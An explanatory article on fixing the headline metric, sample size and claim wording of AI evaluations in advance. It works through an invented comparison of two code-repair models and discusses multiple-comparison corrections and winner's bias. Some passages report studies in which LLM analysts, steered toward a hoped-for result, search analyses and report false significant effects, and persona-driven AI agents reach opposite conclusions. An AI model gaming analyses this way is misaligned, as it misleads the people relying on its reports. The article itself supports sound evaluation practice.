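# Pre-specified and interim decision rules for the metric an AI evaluation reports

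## What an AI evaluation reports, and who decides it

An AI evaluation is an organised test of an AI system. In a benchmark, researchers give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its output. In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the two groups' results. Both designs produce many numbers, and most readers will remember one. Under pre-specified decision rules, researchers choose which number to emphasise before anyone has seen a result. Interim decision rules let them switch partway through to a different number, study size or threshold for a claim, but only at a planned point and on grounds they wrote down beforehand.

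*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts research standards from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, finds that the field has neither common standards nor a common vocabulary. One of its examples is "uplift", a common word for what people gain from AI. Two evaluations can both report uplift but measure different things. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any improvement in human performance as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, uses the word for the help AI might give people who want to do real-world harm. OpenAI seldom uses it, and when it does, it means the change in a model's performance from one version to the next.

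### Two models, 500 tasks, five numbers

This invented example introduces the terms used below. A research team wants to know which of two models, A and B, is better at repairing faulty software. The team collects 500 faulty programs and writes ten automatic checks for each. Each program is a task, and a model fully solves it when the repaired program passes all ten checks. Both models attempt every task five times. Experienced programmers also compare the two models' first repairs side by side, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the one they would rather use.

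The company that built a model is its *developer*. A *grader* is the person, committee or model that scores the outputs, so the programmers are graders here. At the end the team has this table, in which every row except the third refers to first attempts only:

| Number | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully solved | 260 (52%) | 245 (49%) | A |
| Partial credit (average share of checks passed) | 61% | 68% | B |
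| Tasks fully solved within five attempts | 310 (62%) | 345 (69%) | B |
| Cost per solved task | $1.00 | $2.00 | A |
| Graders' preference | 230 tasks | 270 tasks | B |

The table contains no errors, and the disagreements in it have ordinary causes. For example, partial credit rewards B for often completing part of a task it fails to solve, while A tends to either finish a task or make little progress. On the 240 tasks A fails, its repairs pass fewer than two checks in ten on average, while B's repairs pass nearly four in ten on the 255 it fails.

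Success within five attempts depends on how consistent a model is. A model with an even chance of solving each of two tasks on any attempt solves one on average when it tries each task once. If its attempts are independent, its chance of failing the same task five times running is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so with five attempts at each task it solves 1.94 on average. A model that always solves one of the tasks and never the other solves one task whether it gets one attempt at each or five. B resembles the first model more than A does, because B solves 100 more tasks with four further attempts, while A solves only 50 more.

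The right metric depends on how the model will be used. A firm that will let it repair programs unattended needs to know how often the first attempt works. If the firm has good automatic checks, it can discard failures and try again, so the success rate within five attempts is more relevant, along with the total price of those attempts. Programmers who expect to finish the repair by hand may care most about partial credit. *Principles and Guidelines* treats this as a matter of construct validity, which means that a measure captures the ability in question rather than a narrow proxy that is easy to score. A team can consider this question without knowing which model is ahead.

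The *headline metric* is the one measure on which an evaluation's main claim rests. Clinical trials call it the primary endpoint. The *protocol* is the written plan for the evaluation. It covers what the team will measure, how many cases it will use, how it will grade them, and what result would support each claim.

### What luck can do to a lead

Suppose the protocol sets the headline metric as the number of tasks fully solved at the first attempt. A leads by 15 tasks, or three percentage points. The team would like to say that A is better at this kind of task in general, not only on the 500 tasks the team happened to collect.

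Both models solved 200 of the tasks and both failed 195, so those 395 tasks don't help show which model is better. Of the other 105, only A solved 60 and only B solved 45. If the models were equally good, each of those 105 tasks would be like a fair coin toss. 105 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 45, in either direction, about 17% of the time, so luck could easily have produced A's lead.

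A *false positive* is a claimed difference or effect that does not exist. The *significance level*, or alpha, is the maximum false positive rate that researchers commit to for a test, often 5%. With 105 tasks in dispute and a level of 5%, the split would have to reach 64 to 41 before the team could claim a difference. At 60 to 45, the team cannot claim that A is better, but it also cannot claim that the models are equally good, because the test could well have missed a real lead.

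The chance of a miss depends on the test's *power*, the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. If A's true lead over all such tasks is three points, and the models again differ on about 105 of the 500, the split will reach 64 to 41 in roughly one evaluation out of four. If the true lead is six points, it will do so in about four out of five. The team could have worked out before running the evaluation that its power would be decent for a six-point lead and poor for a three-point one.

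A stricter significance level reduces the risk of false positives but also reduces power. *Principles and Guidelines* sets alpha at 0.5% for novel causal claims from trials with human participants. At that level, the comparison of the two models would require a split of 68 to 37, and the chance of detecting a true six-point lead would drop from about 80% to about 50%. The team could restore the lost power by adding tasks, which is much easier than adding participants to a trial, because participants have to be recruited and paid.

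The team may plan other tests in the protocol besides the one on the headline metric. For example, it might specify in advance that it will also compare success within five attempts, how it will do so and how it will interpret the result. This comparison is also a planned test, although the main claim does not depend on it.

An *exploratory result* comes from an analysis that nobody planned. Suppose the team sorts the tasks by type and notices that A is far ahead on the 60 that involve databases. The observation may well be correct, but the team could also have sorted the tasks by programming language, length or age, and some group would favour A by luck. Unless the team kept count of the groupings it tried, nobody can calculate how surprising the database result is. The result suggests a claim, which the team can then test on new database tasks under a protocol that names the comparison.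 AI evaluations leave more room for unplanned choices than they may seem to. *Principles and Guidelines* points to the choice of model settings, the wording of prompts, the preparation of the data and the analysis itself, all of which a published report can easily omit.

### Three moments of choice

The team can pick its headline metric before any data exist. Whoever writes the protocol then makes the choice, usually the researchers, sometimes with a developer or a funder. They know the tasks, what an attempt costs and perhaps how each model did on other tests. They do not know which model will lead on which of the five numbers, so even someone who wants A to win has little basis for picking the metric that favors it.

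Even a team that chooses its metric early may have seen some results. Researchers who tried out their scoring software on thirty tasks have seen thirty results, and a developer with a copy of the tasks may have already run its own model on all of them. *Preregistration*, which means depositing a dated protocol with a third party before the results exist, lets outsiders verify when the team chose its metric, but it doesn't show them what the team or the developer had tried in private.

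A planned interim point comes later, for instance once both models have made a first attempt at 200 of the 500 tasks. An *interim analysis* is any look at the results before data collection ends, and an *interim decision rule* fixes beforehand what that look may change and on what grounds. For example, the protocol could switch the headline metric to partial credit if the two models together fully solve fewer than 5% of their attempts, because a metric on which almost every attempt fails can hardly distinguish the models.

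The people who wrote the rule had seen no results. The person who applies it, preferably a statistician with no stake in either model, has seen some, and how much they reveal depends on the type of look. In a *blinded look*, the statistician sees only pooled results, such as 202 solved tasks in 400 attempts, without a breakdown by model. In an *unblinded look*, the statistician sees each model's results, such as 104 solved tasks for A and 98 for B. A statistician who has seen that comparison and can choose any metric could favour a model, on purpose or without noticing. A rule that leaves the statistician no choice removes most of that risk.

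After the results are in, anyone with the table can choose which metric to report, including the researchers, either developer's marketing staff, a funder or a journalist, and they all know which system leads on every row. A's developer can truthfully announce that A solves more tasks at half the cost, and B's developer can truthfully answer that programmers prefer B and that B solves more tasks when allowed to try again. But luck could easily explain A's lead in solved tasks. It could also explain the graders' preference for B, since 500 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 270 to 230 about 8% of the time. Someone who reads only one of the announcements can't tell how many other numbers its writer passed over, and the more numbers there were to choose from, the more likely it is that luck alone produced a flattering one.

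Studies do not always keep to these moments. Halfway through, a team may discover that one of its checks rejects correct repairs and that the protocol has no rule for this. An *amendment* is a dated change to the protocol, made before the team knows the comparative results. A *deviation* is any difference between the registered plan and the study as carried out, whatever the reason and whether or not it does harm.

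### Why clinical trials had such rules first

Clinical trials needed rules for interim changes long before AI evaluation did. A trial often recruits patients over months or years, and results accumulate while it is running. If early results show convincingly that the new treatment is better, continuing the trial keeps some patients on the worse one. Designers also have to settle details such as the number of patients while they are still unsure of them. Regulators use the results to decide whether to approve a drug, and a careless early look can mislead them. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) warns that the false positive rate can more than double when a trial changes its size in response to the estimated effect and the analysts ignore that change. Trials that stop early for success also tend to overstate the benefit, since they stop when the data happen to look extreme.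 A benchmark run may finish in hours and no patient is waiting on it, so AI researchers had less reason to look at results early or to write rules for doing so.

E20 is a draft guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its own edition. The draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" in response to an interim analysis of the data gathered so far from its participants. "Prospectively planned" means that the possible changes are written in the protocol before the trial starts. The guideline therefore does not cover an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results, or a change based entirely on information from outside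 the trial. By the same standard, the switch to partial credit would be an adaptation if the team wrote the rule before the first attempt, but not if the team switched because of a rival laboratory's publication.

Under the draft, designers should also state beforehand the number and timing of interim analyses and the rule they expect to follow. That rule need not bind them in every case. Suppose a trial plans to continue with whichever of two doses works better, but at the interim analysis both work about equally well and the higher one raises an unexpected safety concern. The FDA text generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the trial's decision-makers depart from the planned rule for such a reason.

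ICH's members endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025 and released it for public comment. That December, the European Medicines Agency's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) still listed it under "Development and Implementation" and left the matching revision of the agency's own guidance for later. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies and European industry groups objected in particular to the demand that they justify an adaptive design, arguing that this would take more effort than a conventional design requires.

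E20 may have become final since then, but this is unconfirmed. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, the Swiss regulator's notice on ICH's June 2026 assembly, lists only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. ICH met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* and GMP Publishing's news page *ICH* both highlight the adoption of a guideline on the stability testing of medicines. GMP Publishing includes the phrase "among other things", so the assembly may also have adopted E20. For now, it is safest to cite E20 as a draft.

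## How picking the metric after the results produces false findings

In the comparison of models A and B, the 5% limit on false positives holds for a single test on a metric chosen in advance. If the team instead looks at all five metrics and announces whichever one shows a significant difference, it has five chances to get a false positive.

### The arithmetic of several chances

Suppose the two models are equally good on every metric, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. One test avoids a false positive 95% of the time. If the metrics are independent, so that the result on one gives no information about the others, two tests both avoid it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. With k metrics and a significance level of alpha, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − alpha)^k, and the chance of at least one false positive is

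1 − (1 − alpha)^k

At a level of 5%, this comes to 14.3% for three metrics, 22.6% for five and 40.1% for ten.

These figures count a false lead for either model. Each developer would advertise only a lead for its own model, which has a 2.5% chance of appearing falsely on any one metric and an 11.9% chance on at least one of five. In about one evaluation in 86, each developer could truthfully announce a significant lead over the other. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) also counts false positives in one direction, because a regulator worries mainly about a drug that falsely appears to help. The false-positive rate rises from 2.5% for one endpoint to about 5% for two, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Claims that require every metric to pass avoid this problem, because a false positive on one metric is not enough to support them.

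Metrics computed from the same outputs are rarely independent. A program that passes all ten checks raises both the number of solved tasks and the partial credit, so a lucky set of tasks tends to help a model on both metrics. In 1,000 evaluations of equally good models, two metrics might each give a false positive 50 times. If the metrics are independent, only two or three evaluations have a false positive on both, and about 97 have at least one. If 25 evaluations have a false positive on both, 75 have at least one. If the metrics always agree, 50 have at least one, so the second metric adds no risk.

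Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated a researcher who measures two moderately correlated outcomes (r = 0.5), such as how much people like a product and what they would pay for it. The researcher tests each outcome and their average, and reports anything significant. This produced a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests at the 5% level. When the researcher could also add participants after a first test that was not significant, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

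### Why the best score is too high

Picking the best number also exaggerates it, even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose two scores have the same true value, and each is independently equally likely to be measured one point too high or too low. Either score alone is right on average. The higher of the two is one point too high in three cases out of four and one point too low in the fourth, so on average it is half a point too high. The best of five such scores is too low only if all five are, which happens one time in 32, so on average it is 0.94 points too high.

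Real errors usually follow a bell curve, and the *standard error* measures their typical size. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), when N candidates are equally good, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. That multiplier is 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

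A's lead over B in solved tasks has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the models were equally good and the team had five independent metrics of that precision, the largest of A's five leads would average about 2.4 points. A's actual lead was three points, which is unremarkable for a lead picked from five.

In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved how large the excess can be when errors do not follow a bell curve. For five independent and equally noisy scores, their bound is 1.41 standard errors. They also examined 448 procedures for selecting among language models or classifiers. When each candidate had its own test items, the typical excess was three quarters of the theoretical maximum for independent errors. For the same total number of items, the excess was markedly smaller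 when every candidate answered every item. The same bias affects a developer who tests several variants of a model and publishes the best.

Reporting a single score only when it is good also biases it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard error. Repeated measurements of the change are accurate on average, but about 16% of them show an improvement by luck, and those overstate the change by an average of 1.53 standard errors. Anyone who keeps only the apparent improvements will therefore believe that a harmful change helps by about half a standard error.

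A significance threshold filters results in the same way. Suppose A's true lead is three points. The evaluation then has only about a one in four chance of reaching the required split of 64 to 41. When it does, the measured lead averages about 5.6 points. This overestimate occurs even if the team chose its metric in advance, and it is a good reason to distrust the size of a significant effect from an evaluation with low power.

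### Eleven language models analyse experiments with no effect

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how much the false positive rate rises when a large language model (LLM) searches through analyses. They took real records of racing drivers, online advertisements, Amazon products and beer reviewers, and randomly labelled each record "treatment" or "control". The labels had no effect on anything, so every significant result was a false positive. They randomly labelled each of the four datasets 60 times, making 240 experiments, and had eleven LLMs each analyse them under two procedures. In the prompt, they told the LLMs that a product team believed the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the effect was significant at the 5% level.

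The LLMs could not choose the outcome. They chose how to adjust for differences that existed before the experiment, by writing a short program that summarised each record's history, such as the number of reviews a product had received in earlier months. A good adjustment reduces noise, and it introduces no bias if the analyst chooses it without seeing the results. Each LLM had ten rounds, and after each one it saw the estimated effect, the confidence interval and the p-value for every program it had tried. (A *p-value* is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. The 17% for A's lead in solved tasks is a p-value.)

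Under one procedure, the LLM had all the data from the start and chose at the end which analysis to report. It reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. Under the other, which He and colleagues call Lock Before Reveal, the LLM received the data in ten batches and had to commit to a program for each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. The final result combined all ten batches and was significant in 5.4% to 7.9% of experiments.

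Pooled across all eleven models, the false positive rate was 11.1% with the search and 6.8% with Lock Before Reveal. He and colleagues say that the search doubled the false positive rate, which is true relative to the nominal 5%. But the LLMs' first programs, written before the models saw any outcome, already had a pooled rate of 7.5%. Against that more realistic baseline, the search raised the rate by about half.

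The difference in false-positive rates came from whether the analysis was chosen before or after seeing the results. When the researchers ran all the programs that the LLMs had written under Lock Before Reveal on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the false-positive rate rose back to between 8.8% and 12.1%. Ten independent tests would have produced a rate of about 40%. The actual rate was much lower because ten adjustments of the same outcome give similar results. Metrics that capture different abilities agree less, so searching across them could well produce more false positives.

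An analyst can also search safely on one part of the data and estimate the effect on the rest, but this leaves less data for the estimate. In separate experiments with a real effect, He and colleagues set aside three of ten batches for the search, and the confidence intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment. A version of Lock Before Reveal that pools every useful program made them 13% to 17% narrower.

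A reader of the final report may have no way to tell that a search took place. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts tested one hypothesis on one dataset under different instructions. The share who judged the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an independent AI review of methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

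### Choosing the model that labels the data

The choice can come even earlier, when researchers use an LLM to turn text into data. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used 18 LLMs and five to seven prompt wordings per task. They then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

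For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This fell to 69.7% with only the seven best models. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to detect it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one found a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it, and could truthfully report using one model with one sensible prompt.

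Researchers can reach wrong conclusions even when they don't choose a configuration for its results. Baumann and colleagues estimated that a randomly chosen configuration would lead to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. The false positive rate alone was between 26% and 33% for every model. This is far above the 5% expected by chance from a single configuration, so trying several configurations can't be the whole explanation. The LLMs also made systematic labelling errors, such as misreading one group's texts more often than the other's.

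Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register every model, prompt and setting in advance and report the results of all of them. This makes it harder to pick a convenient configuration, but a registered one can still be biased. Using 100 human labels and no LLM labels reduced false positives to around 10% but missed many real differences. The LLMs in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and better labellers led to fewer wrong conclusions, so current models may do better. An AI evaluation graded by an LLM involves the same choices of model and prompt.

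### Three ways to correct for several metrics

A team can plan ahead to make claims about several metrics. Suppose it compares models C and D, and C leads on four metrics with p-values of 0.012, 0.016, 0.026 and 0.055. (The p-values are from a worked example in an earlier draft of the FDA guidance.) Without correcting for multiple comparisons, the team would claim the three leads with p-values below 0.05.

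| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed order, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully solved | 0.012 | below 0.0125: claim | below 0.0125: claim | below 0.05: claim |
| Solved within five attempts | 0.016 | above 0.0125: no claim | below 0.0167: claim | below 0.05: claim |
| Partial credit | 0.026 | above 0.0125: no claim | above 0.025: stop | below 0.05: claim |
| Graders' preference | 0.055 | above 0.0125: no claim | not tested | above 0.05: stop |

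The **Bonferroni** method divides alpha by the number of metrics, so each of the four tests uses a significance level of 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 4 × 1.25% = 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the metrics are related. At the stricter level, only the lead in fully solved tasks remains statistically significant.

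**Holm's** method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with the same 0.0125. If it passes, three metrics remain, and the next p-value only has to be below 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167. The one after that has to be below 0.05 / 2 = 0.025. Partial credit has a p-value of 0.026, so it fails and the procedure stops there. The later thresholds can be looser because a metric already correctly claimed to differ can't produce a false claim. Suppose two of the four metrics have no real difference. When the procedure reaches the first of them, both are still untested, so the threshold is at most 0.05 / 2 and the chance that either one passes is at most 5%.

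Under **fixed-order testing**, the team lists the metrics in advance and tests each at the full 5%, but stops at the first failure. In the order of the table, C gets three claims. If the team had put graders' preference first, C would get none. The error rate stays within 5% because a false claim can occur only if the first listed metric with no real difference passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that a failure rules out claims on every later metric, however strong the results. The FDA gives the example of a trial whose first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and whose second has 0.001. The second result is not statistically significant under this method, although it would have been under Bonferroni.

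All three methods make some real differences harder to detect. Suppose that C is truly better on all four metrics, that the metrics are independent, and that a single test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting each lead. Bonferroni lowers that chance to about 62% for each metric, and a team with 500 tasks would need about 710 to restore it to 80%. Holm averages about 73% across the four metrics, and it never makes fewer claims than Bonferroni on the same p-values. If C is truly better on only one metric, however, Holm is hardly more likely than Bonferroni to detect it. Fixed order keeps the 80% chance for the first metric, but it tests each later metric only if all the earlier results were significant, so the chances for the rest are 64%, 51% and 41%. If there is no real difference on the first metric, the team will rarely get to test the second.

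When the metrics are correlated, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. In its earlier draft, FDA estimates that with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between more than two endpoints, Bonferroni's actual false positive rate is between 3% and 4% rather than 5%. Methods that repeatedly resample the study's own data can use the correlation to recover some power, but FDA warns that they usually need large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies for AI evaluations, including several of these methods.

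The same corrections apply when a team compares many models on one metric. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair showed a false difference in 19.2% of simulations without correction and in 4.2% with Bonferroni. It then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm.

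A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts every comparison made, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026) ranks nine models on the older MMLU benchmark and applies the Holm correction to all 36 pairs of models, although the ranking has only eight gaps between neighbours. Three of those eight gaps are not significant after the correction.

The team also has to choose the correction before it sees the p-values. For C and D, the methods described here support anywhere from zero to three claims, so a team that picks among them afterwards is again choosing its result. In Mandujano Reyes's data, switching to another defensible statistical model was enough to put the p-value of one of the three surviving pairs at 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

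## What a protocol fixes in advance

A metric name such as "tasks fully solved" can refer to many different numbers, so a team that registers only the name can still choose among them after seeing the results. Corrections for multiple comparisons don't account for this choice because they treat each metric as a single number. A protocol removes this choice if two people, working separately from the same protocol and outputs, would publish the same sentence about the results.

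Suppose the team comparing models A and B has registered only "tasks fully solved" as its metric. A leads by 260 to 245 if the team counts only first attempts and scores every crash and refusal as a failure. The protocol doesn't specify either rule, and changing either one could change the result.

### What the name leaves open

A protocol fixes **the quantity to be estimated**, which depends on whether the 500 tasks are the whole subject of the evaluation or a sample from a larger class. In its statistical report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions behind it. The two may differ and need different calculations, as the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported. Suppose A and B each give the same answer every time they attempt a given task. A's lead on these 500 tasks is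 then exactly 15, with no uncertainty. As evidence about other faulty programs, however, the result is still a split of 60 to 45, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 17% of the time. If the protocol left the quantity open, A's developer could report a certain lead while B's developer reported a tie from the same result.

In trials with people, some participants ignore the AI system they receive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the effect of being assigned the AI the main analysis and the effect on those who used it a secondary check. For example, if assignment raises the average score by 4 points, 80% of the assigned group used the AI, and nobody in the control group did, the estimated effect on users is 4 / 0.8 = 5 points.

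**Aggregation.** Suppose A solves 42 of the 60 database tasks and 218 of the other 440, while B solves 21 and 224. If every task counts equally, A leads by three points. If the two types of task count equally, A averages 59.8% and B averages 43.0%, a lead of almost 17 points. The result for a composite of several metrics also depends on the weights. A leads by three points on fully solved tasks and trails by seven on partial credit, so A wins a weighted average of the two if fully solved tasks get more than 70% of the weight, and B wins if they get less.

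**Attempts.** B overtakes A somewhere between two and five attempts, so the ranking depends on how many attempts are allowed. Giving both models the same number is one way to make the comparison fair, and giving them the same budget is another. An attempt costs 52 cents with A and 98 cents with B, so equal budgets give A nearly two attempts for each of B's. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) makes the same point about limits on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), turns and time, since a researcher can raise the limits for one condition until it performs as hoped.

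A protocol should fix the grader and its version. Suppose an LLM replaces the ten automatic checks. Its first version accepts only complete repairs, but the grader's developer then releases an update that also accepts repairs passing eight or nine checks. If 20 of A's failed repairs and 45 of B's fall in that range, B now leads by 290 to 280. The metric has the same name but now counts some partial repairs as successes. Vaccaro therefore has researchers register the grading model's exact version, its prompt, and what they will do when graders disagree or the grading model refuses. For human graders, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a minimum level of agreement, for example an intraclass correlation above 0.70 (1 means perfect agreement), and checks for drift in their standards during the study.

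**Refusals and failed runs.** Suppose ten of A's runs and fifty of B's end without a program, because the model refused or the software crashed. If these count as failures, A leads by 52% to 49%. If the team leaves them out, A solves 260 of 490 (53.1%) and B solves 245 of 450 (54.4%), so B leads. Rerunning them could give a third result. A sensible rule depends on the cause, because a refusal is part of the model's behavior and a network outage is not. The protocol can count refusals as failures and allow one rerun after an outage, provided it also defines how to tell them apart.

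**Exclusions.** Any large set of tasks includes some with vague instructions or faulty checks, and a team that looks for faults after seeing the results will find them in whichever tasks it inspects. Of the 105 tasks that separate the models, B alone solved 45. If the team discards six of those as defective, the split becomes 60 to 39 and A's lead is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 4.4%. Six tasks are only 1.2% of the benchmark, and each exclusion might be defensible. The team can avoid this problem by excluding tasks before either model runs, or by having someone judge them without knowing which model solved them. The equivalent for participants in *Principles and Guidelines* is to set criteria in advance, report a count and a reason for every exclusion, and give the results with and without the people excluded.

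These choices multiply. Vaccaro tested whether LLMs show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. He combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1. Some of this range comes from using one question at a time, which few researchers would do, and some reflects real differences between models. Even so, a researcher could report "consistent" anchoring in three models from different companies and omit the other six.

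Readers can seldom reconstruct such choices from a published score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results on 635 benchmarks for *Evaluation Cards*. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

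### How many tasks

A sample size calculation needs a significance level, a power, and the smallest difference worth detecting. For example, a team might want an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that solves 70% of tasks and one that solves 75%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

The test declares a difference when the measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, or 2.80 in all. If each model gets its own independent set of n tasks, the squared standard error of the gap is [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

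n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these rates, n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 tasks for each model.

If both models attempt the same tasks, each task contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gap. With d for the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds, and δ for the difference in success rates, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

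If the models disagree on 15% of tasks, n = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 460 shared tasks. That is about 920 attempts in total, compared with 2,500 on separate tasks. Sharing tasks reduces the number of attempts because some tasks are easy or hard for both models. If one model's success on a task gave no information about the other's, the models would disagree on 40% of tasks and the second formula would give the same 1,250.

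Both formulas assume independent tasks. Five faulty programs from one software project may share a quirk that favours A, in which case they carry less information than five programs from different projects. With m tasks per project and a correlation of r between their contributions to the gap, the team must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. For five tasks per project and a correlation of 0.25, that doubles the requirement to about 920 shared tasks, and extra attempts at the same tasks do not make up for missing ones.

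A and B disagree on 21% of tasks, so 500 tasks are too few to detect a true lead of three points with 80% power. That would take about 1,820. If the team doesn't fix the number of tasks in advance, it can keep adding them until the metric it prefers looks good.

At the 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines* sets for new causal claims, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and every required sample grows by about 70%. The comparison of 70% with 75% would need about 2,120 tasks per model if each model gets separate tasks, or 790 if both get the same ones. For trials with people, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no earlier studies exist. At 80% power, detecting an effect of 0.3 takes roughly 300 people per group at the 0.5% level and 175 at the 5% level. An effect of 0.4 takes roughly 170 and 100. Testing whether the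 effect differs between, for example, novices and experts takes about four times as many people.

### The threshold and the sentence

A threshold specifies the kind of claim as well as the significance level. A's three-point lead over B has a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, from about −1 to +7 points. The interval includes zero, so the team can't claim that A is better. But it excludes a deficit of two points or more, so a team free to change its question could announce that A is "at least as good as B, within two points". In trials, this is called a non-inferiority claim, and it is legitimate if the team chose the question and the two-point margin beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines* instructs researchers to state in the abstract whether a trial tests superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, or is only exploratory, partly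 so that readers can tell if the kind of claim has changed.

The same guidelines discourage the words "significant" and "non-significant" in favour of a scale from "suggestive" to "very strong". The scale conveys more than a yes-or-no verdict, but a team can choose among its three labels unless the protocol specifies which p-values correspond to each.

The last item to fix is the wording. For A and B, the protocol could contain these sentences, with the numbers left blank:

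- If A leads and the p-value is below 0.05: "On tasks of this kind, A fully solves more than B at the first attempt, by __ points (95% interval __ to __)."
- If B leads and the p-value is below 0.05: the same sentence with the names exchanged.
- Otherwise: "This evaluation did not establish which model fully solves more tasks at the first attempt. The data are compatible with differences from __ to __ points."

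The invented results fit the third sentence. Teams rarely draft that sentence because they don't expect to need it, and when they do, the table has four other rows that are more attractive to report. With the wording fixed, the report can still mention programmers' preference for B further down, but not as a substitute for the missing lead. For trials, *Principles and Guidelines* gives a similar template, which covers the people and tasks, the people's access to AI, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison group and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than the study's design allows.

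### What current guidance asks for

Developers have an interest in leaving these items open. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) observes that the largest AI companies disclose very little in their system cards about why they chose the benchmarks they report, or whether they ran others. To address this, it proposes a protocol for AI evaluations of every kind. *PREP-Eval v1.0* has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and review. Vaccaro's template is for experiments that study AI agents the way psychologists study people.

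| | *Principles and Guidelines* | Carro and colleagues | Vaccaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline metric | One primary outcome, or a composite with justified weights | Success criteria, stated as metrics and their uncertainty | Primary outcome or outcomes, test and decision rule |
| Significance level | 0.5% for new causal claims | Left to the evaluator | Left to the researcher, but registered |
| Pilot runs | With people outside the main study; report findings and resulting changes | After registration; document changes | Before registration; disclose prompts and models tried |
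| Later changes | Report original and modified analyses | Explain deviations in the final report | Disclose and justify deviations |

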